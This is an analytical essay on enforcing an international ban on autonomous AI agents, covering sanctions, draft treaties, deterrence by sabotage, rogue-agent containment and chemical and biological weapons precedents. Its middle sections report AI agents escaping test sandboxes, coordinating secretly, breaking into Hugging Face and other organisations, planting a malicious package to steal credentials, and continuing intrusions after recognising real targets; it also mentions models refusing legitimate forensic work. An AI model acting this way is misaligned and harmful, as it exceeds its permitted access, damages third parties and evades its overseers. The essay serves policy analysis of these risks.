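A company is the easiest violator to stop. It has an address, a bank account and an electricity bill, and its government can send the police. When the US government made Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June 2026, it needed legal authority over the company but didn't need its own AI. A cloud provider can close a company's account, and a utility can disconnect its data centre. Enforcement is harder if the company's government protects it, because the enforcers are then dealing with a state.

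Export controls on chips are the mildest serious measure against a state, but they work slowly because the state keeps the chips it has. Suppose it owns 10,000 chips and, to use an invented rate, a fifth of those still working fail each year. After three years of a perfect embargo, about 5,100 would still work. It would take more than 20 years for the number to fall to 100, which is still enough to run a small group of agents. An embargo can keep a country from training a frontier model, but it does much less to keep it from running agents on models it already has.

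Sabotage is quicker. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. People wrote it without AI agents, so a universal ban wouldn't rule out such operations. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, so the worm did little more than delay Iran's program.

Air strikes can destroy a large data centre, and a government can't easily protect one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But a government that only wants to run agents doesn't need a large data centre. It can put 100 chips in a shipping container, which is harder to find than to destroy.

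None of this works well against an agent that has already spread. Suppose it has copies on 200 servers in 30 countries, most of them belonging to businesses that don't know it is there. Sanctions have no effect on it. Cutting the power to a data centre stops the copies inside and everything else running there, perhaps including a hospital's records. Bombing the building does the same and causes far more damage. If the enforcers stop 190 copies, the other ten can spread again. Cloud providers may be able to close the accounts it uses if they can recognise them, but the rest depends on technical means of finding and removing the agent.

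| Instrument | Against a state | Against a company | Against an agent on many machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | Slow, and weak against a great power | Strong if it needs foreign banks or customers | Useless |
| Chip export controls | Slow, since old chips keep working | Strong before it has the chips | Too late |
| Cutting off power | Usually takes an attack | Quick, if its government agrees | Stops some copies and many innocent users |
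| Cutting off cloud access | Works only for chips rented abroad | Quick | Helps if providers can recognise its accounts |
| Sabotage | Delays a large project | Rarely necessary | Stops some copies |
| Strikes on data centres | Can destroy large sites, but risks war | Only if a state protects it | Nearly useless |

### Protective Actions

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues starts with trade restrictions. Parties to the agreement normally couldn't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country outside it. They could sell that country other advanced chips, including those in most modern phones, only with authorisation and tracking. The country could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centre, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could end this too. If it joined, it could buy AI chips and run them under inspection. Bush's 1991 proposal to deny chemical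 materials to states outside the CWC followed the same principle, but computer chips are harder to do without than those materials.

When a party breaks the rules, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, require it to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. A party may also act alone, without waiting for the council, against any country inside or outside the agreement if it has credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence or is about to.

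The draft sets conditions for these attacks. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try milder steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or use the attack to replace a government. The other parties, including the one under attack, promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression, so a government that signed would agree in advance to accept a justified raid on its own data centres.

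Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force to defend themselves whatever a treaty allowed, and that clear rules make the threat more credible and easier to limit. They want force available mainly against governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a superintelligence.

Advance consent would answer some of the legal objections raised over Syria, but only for parties, since a treaty can't bind a country that hasn't joined. The draft justifies action against other countries by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model that might become dangerous next year is far from either.

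The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite also give reason to worry about enforcing a ban by force. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out until 2002. In 2003 both governments invaded, convinced that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and found no active programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors. Both times, using force left the enforcers with less information. Under the draft, the attacking government judges its own evidence and the council reviews the case only afterwards, even though the invasion of Iraq showed how badly governments can judge such evidence.

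Protective Actions must be proportionate, so they fit a ban on agents less well than a ban on superintelligence. Bombing a data centre may be proportionate if the project inside could kill everyone, but it's hard to say the same if a ministry is secretly running fifty agents to write software. A ban on agents would need lighter penalties for ordinary violations, such as confiscating chips. It would also need an agreed threshold, in the number of agents or in their abilities, at which force becomes lawful. Without one, governments would either ignore small violations or make threats of war that nobody believed.

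### Two governments with vetoes

Suppose a Brazilian laboratory wants to train a medical model with 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing at the laboratory. If the model needs more than 10^24 FLOP, Brazil must ask for an exemption, which either the United States or China can veto. Brazil may suggest changing the rule, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement. The council starts with only the United States and China as members, and it acts only when both agree.

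American laboratories would also need a Chinese inspector's signature, so the arrangement would restrict powerful states too. Its two tiers differ in their authority to apply the prohibition, change it and make exceptions to it.

Besides speed, Scher and colleagues argue for this on the practical grounds that no agreement can work without both countries, which would have an outsized say over AI under any rules, and that each would insist on checking the other for itself. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats on the council.

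A country with a veto can use it to protect itself, as well as its allies, as Russia has done for an ally in the Security Council. On this council, neither the United States nor China could lose a vote about its own violations. Another party could still take Protective Actions against them without a vote, but hardly any country could risk attacking either one. In practice, only China could enforce the ban on the United States, and vice versa. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can switch off each other's chips.

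The power to amend is a bigger problem. If the United States and China wanted a joint laboratory to train a larger model, they could grant it an exemption or rewrite the limit, and no other party would have a vote. The universal ban would then become a two-tier regime. Their distrust of each other makes such a deal unlikely at first, but they also share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they drafted most of the NPT together. Under the CWC, by contrast, a single party can block an amendment by voting against it.

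*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the draft, with much of the same text but a different council. Five of the council's 15 seats are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and all the parties elect the other ten members. A majority can order a challenge inspection and nobody has a veto, so eight elected members could send inspectors into an American data centre over the objections of all five permanent members. This is much closer to equal authority, though Britain and France would keep permanent seats that India lacks, and it also makes the treaty harder for Washington or Beijing to sign.

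A treaty could take a middle position between the two versions by letting a small council tighten the rules alone but requiring a vote of all the parties to relax them. The argument from speed supports letting the council act quickly when somebody discovers a dangerous new method. It doesn't support letting the same two governments loosen the rules by themselves, because a delay in loosening them means losing some benefits but creates no new danger. The United States and China might still refuse, but other countries would have a better reason to trust the ban.

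### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Wang would leave advanced AI in the hands of the great powers and have them threaten each other's most dangerous projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence has reason to stop it, because the rival may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Each side therefore expects the other to wreck any such project before it succeeds, so neither starts one.

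The threats escalate in steps, beginning with a government spying on its rival's developers. It might then steal a model or secretly sabotage its training, and after that openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply. The next step is bombing, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to agree on these steps beforehand, so that neither mistakes a hacked cooling system for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, and inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

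"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, rejects a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It argues that governments will break their treaties without the threat of force. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes the threat of force, and several of its Protective Actions are the same acts of sabotage that MAIM relies on. The two plans differ mainly in what triggers action. The MIRI draft sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which both sides know in advance, while under MAIM each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable.

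MAIM has a serious weakness. If a rival releases a slightly better model every two months, no single release seems worth a war, but after two years the rival may be far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that a government would act on the overall direction, as governments do with nuclear programmes. MAIM also has an advantage over abolition, because the great powers would keep their agents and could use them for defence. But every power that keeps agents can lose control of them, and the models would keep improving up to a limit that nobody has set.

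MAIM is also designed for large projects with an identifiable owner. A rival's training run fills a building, takes months and is backed by a government that fears retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing one capable agent without safeguards, which might then copy itself across scattered data centres and steal money to pay for more. They rely on keeping chips and dangerous models away from people who might misuse them to prevent this.

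## Stopping a rogue agent when nobody may run agents

A treaty that abolished agents would make rogue ones rarer, but it couldn't prevent them all. Someone could build an agent on an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. A government's secret programme or a laboratory in a country that never joined could lose control of one. If the treaty permits some research on agents, one could also escape from a permitted laboratory.

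The defenders' position depends a lot on where the agent came from. They can study an open model in advance by downloading its weights. A secret programme may have something better that nobody outside has seen, and its government will probably deny that the agent exists. A permitted laboratory should be the easiest source to deal with, since it can report the escape and switch off its own computers. But in the summer of 2026 two leading AI companies discovered that agents had got out of their tests, and neither had noticed quickly.

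### What caught the agents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that were supposed to work separately left each other messages, divided up the work and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. Most already had the right answer but had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

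Hugging Face detected the intruders itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts to separate real signals from noise, and that several signals together revealed the attack. The model only sorted alerts, so it was an AI service. The company then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' entry into the company's main systems to Saturday 11 July and the end of their access to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

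Hugging Face used agents to work out what the intruders had done, analyzing a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried the best commercial models, but they refused to process real attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open model. An abolition treaty might allow this if a person approved each step. A service could also have done much of the work. An analyst could have fed it the log in about 170 batches of 100 events and asked the same questions about each, though she would have had to choose which leads to follow. The extra time would be a serious problem mainly if the intruder were still active.

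OpenAI discovered the attack later than Hugging Face, the company its agents had broken into. In late May one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp how serious this was. They fixed the damage and testing resumed. A security alert exposed the agents on 19 July, 11 days after they regained internet access. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys and learned that it had already done so.

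OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may slightly overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI had already improved some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The monitors also need access to the agent's reasoning, which is available to the owner of the computers running the agent but not to the victim of an attack.

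The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, three Claude models had between them entered the real systems of three organisations. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, although the models' instructions said there was none. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

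In one of those incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Running the package there gave Claude passwords or keys from that machine, which it used to get further into the company's systems.

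| Where the agents went | What noticed them | How long it took | What stopped them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Its own alerts, sorted by a language model | Two days from entry to removal | Staff closed the holes and replaced keys |
| OpenAI's internal systems | A security alert | 11 days after agents regained internet access | Staff ended the test runs |
| Three organisations (Claude) | Anthropic's later review of its records | About three months for the earliest | No defender; one model stopped by itself |
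| PyPI | Automatic checks | About an hour | Automatic removal of the package |

Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, after concluding that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs but continued. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the others. A treaty can't rely on this restraint, because someone who runs an illegal agent can train it out of the agent.

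Services and people were enough to end these incidents, but the conditions were favourable. The agents were running in the companies' own tests, so once a company knew what was happening, it could end the run. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself elsewhere, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests its model did. Two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. That would help against an agent on the developer's own computers, but not against a copy on someone else's server.

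The incidents also support a ban, since a treaty that forbade such tests would have prevented all of them. But a ban would first eliminate accidents at law-abiding companies, which are the easiest to stop because the company wants to help. The remaining rogue agents would more often come from somebody with a reason to hide them.

### Drexler's case for building defences first

Drexler argued in 2019 that AI services could protect the world from a rogue agent, as long as the services came first. His argument has four steps:

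1. Services become extremely capable before any rogue agent does, because developers can get the abilities they want without building agents.
2. Governments and companies use these services to design defences, while other services search for ways through them. The designers close the gaps.
3. Nobody interferes with this work, because no hostile agent is capable enough yet.
4. A rogue agent that appears later faces defences that systems at least as capable as itself have built and tested. It can't do much damage, even if nobody manages to destroy it.

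This doesn't require everyone to obey a ban. Drexler expected that if powerful agents with their own aims emerged, they would probably do so in a world that already had superhuman services. He also accepted that services could help people build dangerous agents and make criminals more capable.

Events have already contradicted the first step. Today's services and agents use the same models, and Hugging Face faced a swarm of agents before anyone had built the defences Drexler described. A ban might restore the order he described by stopping agents while services kept improving, but any model that makes a better service would also make a better illegal agent. Freezing both would leave attackers and defenders about where they are now, so defenders would gain only what they could build with existing models.

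In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) want governments to protect model weights and developers to build security into their systems from the start. Such work takes years and helps only when organisations install the results, so a hospital that still runs a ten-year-old operating system would not benefit from even a perfect new defence until it installed it.

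Drexler's defenders also have ample resources. A ban with a register of chips would help them, because they could use whole data centres openly while a rogue agent had to rely on stolen computing power. But ample resources overall don't make every defender strong. The agent can choose the weakest of many targets, such as a small town's waterworks with one part-time technician.

The argument also depends on wide surveillance, because an agent must be detected before anyone can contain it. Detection was poor in 2026. OpenAI had good monitors but left them off, and the two organisations that Claude entered would not have found out if Anthropic hadn't told them. Watching every network closely enough would probably catch more agents, but it would also let governments or companies see nearly everything people do online. That raises the same privacy problem as reading everybody's chatbot conversations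 to enforce the ban.

### Repairs that outlast the agents

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of service, called Scientist AI. One part forms theories to explain what it observes, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system is meant to have no goals in the world and to take no actions there. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guard. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action will cause harm, and a simple program would block the action if the chance is too high.

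Under a ban, Scientist AI would have no legal agents to guard, but it could still judge commands arriving at a hospital's server, whoever sent them, and help researchers design defences. The 2025 proposal is a plan, so it doesn't show how well such a system would work against an agent trying to look harmless. Scientist AI would also be easy to misuse, because a small program that carried out its answers would turn it into an agent.

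There is more evidence for automatic repair, but it comes from agents. In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of a competition to find and fix security flaws. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. The competitors' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems worked without human help, deciding what to examine and testing their own repairs. A service could look at one piece of code at a time and suggest a fix, but a person would have to direct the search, and the work would probably be much slower.

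Another approach is to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In 2009 Australian researchers did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had fewer than 9,000 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, and most software is far larger. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the labour is less of an obstacle. But the AI systems that write long proofs often work as agents, trying a step, reading the checker's error message and trying again. A proof also covers only what people thought to specify, and proving that a program never hands out a password doesn't stop an employee from doing so.

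Agents did much of this work, but its results remain useful without them. A repaired program stays repaired, and an ordinary program can check a finished proof. Governments could therefore use agents heavily before the ban took effect to repair the software that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on. The benefit would fade as new software brought new flaws, which people and services would have to find. Still, this is the most practical form of Drexler's advice, and it requires the ban to start late enough to leave time for the repairs.

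### Five hours and eighteen minutes

The best agents are now very good at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, which has stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

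The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the setup gave them a head start. More importantly, the network had no security team to watch for intruders, cut off machines or change passwords, so the result shows what agents can do to a network that nobody is actively defending. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

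Agents still fail against some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, the company whose test environment the Claude models had left. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% in each of the lower three categories.

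A poor result in such tests is not very reassuring, though. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's network, yet a model of comparable scale led the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents that share their discoveries can apparently do more than one agent alone.

Defenders can stop a five-hour attack only if they notice it and respond within five hours. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a suspicious run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. People can meet that deadline if the alert comes early and someone is awake. Hugging Face took two days over a weekend, which would have been far too slow.

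If even 30 minutes is too long, the response has to be automatic. Suppose the hospital has a monitor that scores every command on its network and a rule that disconnects any machine whose score is too high. The monitor performs one bounded task and the rule takes one fixed action, so neither is an agent. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for its most severe alerts. But if the hospital's monitor checks a million commands a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, the hospital loses ten machines a day to false alarms. An attacker could also trigger the monitor deliberately to shut down the operating theatres.

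A more discerning system would cause fewer false alarms and be harder to fool, but it would be an autonomous agent unless somebody approved each step. It would look at a suspicious machine, decide what to check next, follow the intruder to another server, change the passwords there and return later to see whether the intruder had come back. Services can respond fast enough without such a system when the right response is simple enough to write down beforehand. Against an intruder that adapts, a defender who wants both speed and judgement would need an agent that abolition would forbid.

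The treaty might allow some defense if it limited how long AI systems could act without approval. If the limit were an hour, a defensive program could chase an intruder for 50 minutes and then ask a person whether to continue. An attacker could use the same hour, but would ignore the limit anyway.

### Last resorts

None of these defences removes an agent that has already copied itself around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme responses for RAND, an American research organisation, assuming the agent threatened a catastrophe. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone, so he left out local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre.

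One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the agent runs on. A single explosion produces a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then the result would be uncertain, because a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold and other large computing facilities may be fairly well shielded too. The power grid would probably suffer more than the data centres, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

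Shutting down the internet would slow the agent's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but no single switch can do this. The United States might be able to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable agent could keep its own list of addresses. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. The agent would still be on the computers it already occupied. People would have to remove it without using the internet, while hospitals and banks tried to work offline.

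Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the agent with specialised AI. He describes two kinds of program:

- "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue agent needs.
- A "hunter/killer AI" would spread in the same way, find copies of the agent and delete them.

Vermeer thinks hunter programs are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still speculative. A hunter's main advantage is that it could have whole data centres behind it, while the rogue agent has to steal its computing power. The main problem is keeping the hunter under control. Vermeer doubts that a program with much less independence than the rogue agent could compete with it, and a program with as much independence might escape too.

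Vermeer calls the vermin tools because their designers would remove or restrict their agency. But a program that breaks into computers, adapts to resistance and carries on without approval is an autonomous agent under almost any definition a treaty could use. A universal ban would therefore prohibit the option that RAND's study considers most promising, unless the treaty made an exception for defence. Vermeer treats an off switch for the vermin as optional, since the rogue agent might find and use it, but vermin released without one would be rogue agents themselves.

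RAND has also simulated the politics of such a crisis. In 2025 it ran the same two-hour exercise four times, with 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former US government officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

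The players struggled most with the week in which they didn't know who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan if it was China, but to get China's help at once in locking down networks if it was a rogue agent, and they couldn't do both. A week of uncertainty is realistic, since OpenAI took nine days from the agents' entry into Hugging Face to connect the attack with its own models, even though everybody involved was trying to find the source. Identifying the culprit might be even harder under a ban, because a government whose secret agent had escaped would have to admit to violating the treaty before it could ask for help.

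In all four exercises, players wanted a private channel to China that both sides had set up before the crisis. A treaty could provide one, along with inspectors who already knew where most of the chips were. Vermeer likewise expects coordination agreed in advance to offer better options than anything Washington could do alone. A universal ban has these advantages over a world without rules, and none of them depends on anybody having agents.

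At least some players in every exercise also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably take AI-enabled defences. This is informed opinion rather than a test result, because the exercises didn't simulate any defence. It is compatible with abolishing agents if AI services turn out to be enough. But it suggests that officials in a real crisis would look for agents very quickly, whatever the treaty said.

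### Fewer incidents, but worse ones

Abolition would probably reduce the number of rogue agents and increase the harm that each one does. Whether that is a good exchange depends on two ratios. If N₀ is the number of incidents without a ban and h₀ the average harm of each, and N₁ and h₁ are the same figures under a ban, the ban reduces total harm when

h₁/h₀ < N₀/N₁.

In an example with invented numbers, there are ten incidents without a ban, and each does one unit of harm, for a total of 10. A ban cuts the incidents to two, but each does three units of harm because defenders without agents take longer to respond. The total falls to 6. The harm per incident could rise fivefold before the ban stopped reducing total harm.

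Averages like these hide the worst case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity and duration. An incident that nobody can ever reverse is much more serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose one of the two incidents under the ban were irreversible and did 1,000 units of harm. The total would be 1,003, and the eight incidents that the ban prevented would matter little by comparison.

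If each incident has a chance q of being unrecoverable, which would add extra harm U, the expected harm is N(h + qU). The table uses U = 1,000, and all its numbers are invented.

| Rule | Incidents | Ordinary harm of each | Chance that each is unrecoverable | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Freeze | 8 | 1 | 0.1% | 16 |
| Abolition, weak defences | 2 | 3 | 1% | 26 |
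| Abolition, strong defences | 2 | 3 | 0.3% | 12 |

With weak defences, abolition is now worse than no ban, although it still prevents four fifths of the incidents. It does better than no ban only if q stays below 0.7%, and better than the freeze only if q stays below 0.5%. If U is extremely large, as it would be for human extinction, the ordinary harm becomes negligible and only N × q matters. A ban that cuts incidents to a fifth then helps if it makes each remaining incident less than five times as likely to be unrecoverable.

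Nobody knows the real values. Anthropic's six intrusions in 141,006 runs are about one in 23,500, but these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would go rogue. The ordinary harm has been modest so far. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyberattacks of all kinds have mostly fallen short of strategic effect, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. The chance of an unrecoverable incident matters most, but nobody can estimate it from past incidents, because all of them were recoverable.

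q probably rises as models improve. If it went up tenfold in the world without a ban, expected harm there would rise from 20 to 110. Preventing that increase is the main benefit of a freeze. Defenders would also keep their agents under a freeze, and each repair would count for more because next year's attackers would not be much better at finding what the defenders had missed. But the agents that remained legal might include some that can take over an undefended company network in an afternoon.

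Abolition without a freeze has the opposite weakness, because violators would have stronger agents every year while defenders still had none. Combining the two would limit violators to old models. Exempting a few agents for defence might further reduce the harm from each incident, but it would also create more places from which an agent could escape.

If abolition is dangerous because defences are weak, the freeze should come first. Governments could spend a few years using existing agents to repair software and train security staff, then ban those agents too. During those years the world would still have the incidents expected under a freeze, about eight in the invented example. Governments might also come to depend on their defensive agents and refuse to give them up when the ban was due.

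## Keeping a few agents for defence

A ban that applies to everyone can still include a defensive exemption, which lets people keep a small amount of the banned thing to develop protection against it. The CWC and the BWC both have one. An army, for example, needs sarin to test whether its masks stop it. A treaty abolishing AI agents could make a similar exception for people who need to test defences against a rogue agent. A freeze wouldn't need this exception for existing agents, since people could keep using them.

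### One tonne of poison

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each party to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. A party may also acquire no more than one tonne a year. It must be able to justify the types and quantities it has, so a country that needs 50 grams to test masks may not hold more than that.

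Most production must take place at a single small facility. Each of its reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres, and its production lines must not be set up to run continuously. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it, but a laboratory that makes nerve gas for protective work, such as testing masks, must declare any amount.

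The owner of a new facility must send the OPCW diagrams and a list of equipment 180 days before it opens, and then report each year what it made, used and stored. According to the OPCW (2025), 24 states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39%, compared with 3% of the plants that make ordinary organic chemicals.

A tonne of chemical agent could kill many people in a crowded city but is very little for an army. The reserve that Bush wanted in 1989 would have been about 500 times as large. Malta is allowed to keep as much as the United States, so the exemption doesn't create two tiers of states.

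Countries without such a facility can still get help. Article X, in the text published by the OPCW, gives a party the right to assistance if someone has used chemical weapons against it, or if any state threatens it with something the treaty forbids. Ukraine invoked this right in March 2022 to request detectors, alarms, protective equipment and antidotes, according to Arms Control Today's *Ukraine Seeks Protection Against Possible Chemical Attack*. By May 2023 the OPCW was training Ukrainian first responders and supplying detection equipment, as Bila (2023) told the other parties on Ukraine's behalf.

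### No number for germs

The BWC allows germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" but sets no maximum quantity. A weight limit would be less useful for germs because they multiply. The treaty also doesn't restrict the work to particular sites, and it has no inspectors.

The United States at first interpreted the exemption fairly narrowly. A 1975 White House memorandum allowed studies of the country's vulnerability to germ weapons but did not authorise creating new germs or ways of spreading them. In 1989, according to the Acronym Institute, the Defense Department described its programme as unclassified and said it didn't include "any weapons, even defensive ones". By the late 1990s some agencies had secretly gone further.

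### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001, The New York Times disclosed three of these projects. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark compares each with the wording of the BWC.

- **Clear Vision** (1997–2000) copied a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. The CIA feared that such bombs were for sale and had failed to buy one. A contractor, Battelle, filled the copies with harmless substitutes for the germs and tested in a wind tunnel how they would fall. According to intelligence officials, they had no fuse.
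- **Bacchus** (1999–2000) was a germ factory that a Defense Department agency built in Nevada with equipment anyone could buy. The agency wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The factory made two pounds of harmless bacteria in particles small enough to inhale.
- **Jefferson** included a plan to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax. In a paper published in 1997, Russian scientists had described how it killed hamsters protected by Russia's standard vaccine. The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to test the American vaccine against it but hadn't received a sample from Russia. It planned to make a gram or less.

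In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) on the day of the disclosure, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that the agency had not made the strain and that legal reviews were continuing. Enemark writes as if the agency had already made it.

Clarke defended the work by saying that soldiers needed protection against surprises and that the treaty allowed small quantities for this purpose. She said lawyers and Congress had been kept informed. But Tucker reports in *Biological Threat Assessment* that nobody told Congress that secret studies now went beyond the 1975 limits, and that some of the work took place without the full knowledge of the National Security Council's staff.

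The legal dispute was mostly about Clear Vision. Article I of the BWC allows or bans germs according to their purpose, but it bans equipment "designed" to spread them for hostile purposes, with no exception for defence. Enemark compares the bomb to a rifle used to stir paint, which is still designed as a weapon even though its owner's intention is peaceful. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators of the treaty, said they had never meant to allow such devices for defence, because any country could then build all the parts of a weapon and call them protective. The critics seem to be right about the wording. The 1990 American law that implements the treaty may be one source of confusion, because it does allow delivery systems for protective purposes.

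Bacchus is harder to judge, because the bacteria were harmless but the factory could have made anthrax. Enemark considers Jefferson the easiest to defend, since it aimed to copy an existing threat. But Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) quotes a Russian official who said that developing a new strain of anthrax would break the treaty, although the strain came from Russia.

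Secrecy probably did more harm than any of the experiments. The United States had left all three projects out of the annual reports it sent to other parties, and Tucker thinks that if Iran had done the same work, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, a European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. But public criticism was mild. Leonard commented that an arguable violation seldom becomes a big issue unless some government has another reason to raise it.

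Weeks later, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the anthrax appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory. If so, somebody turned material kept for protection into a weapon without having to break in. Tucker considers trusted insiders a greater danger than burglars, because a scientist can carry a culture out in a small vial.

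### What a sample of an agent would be

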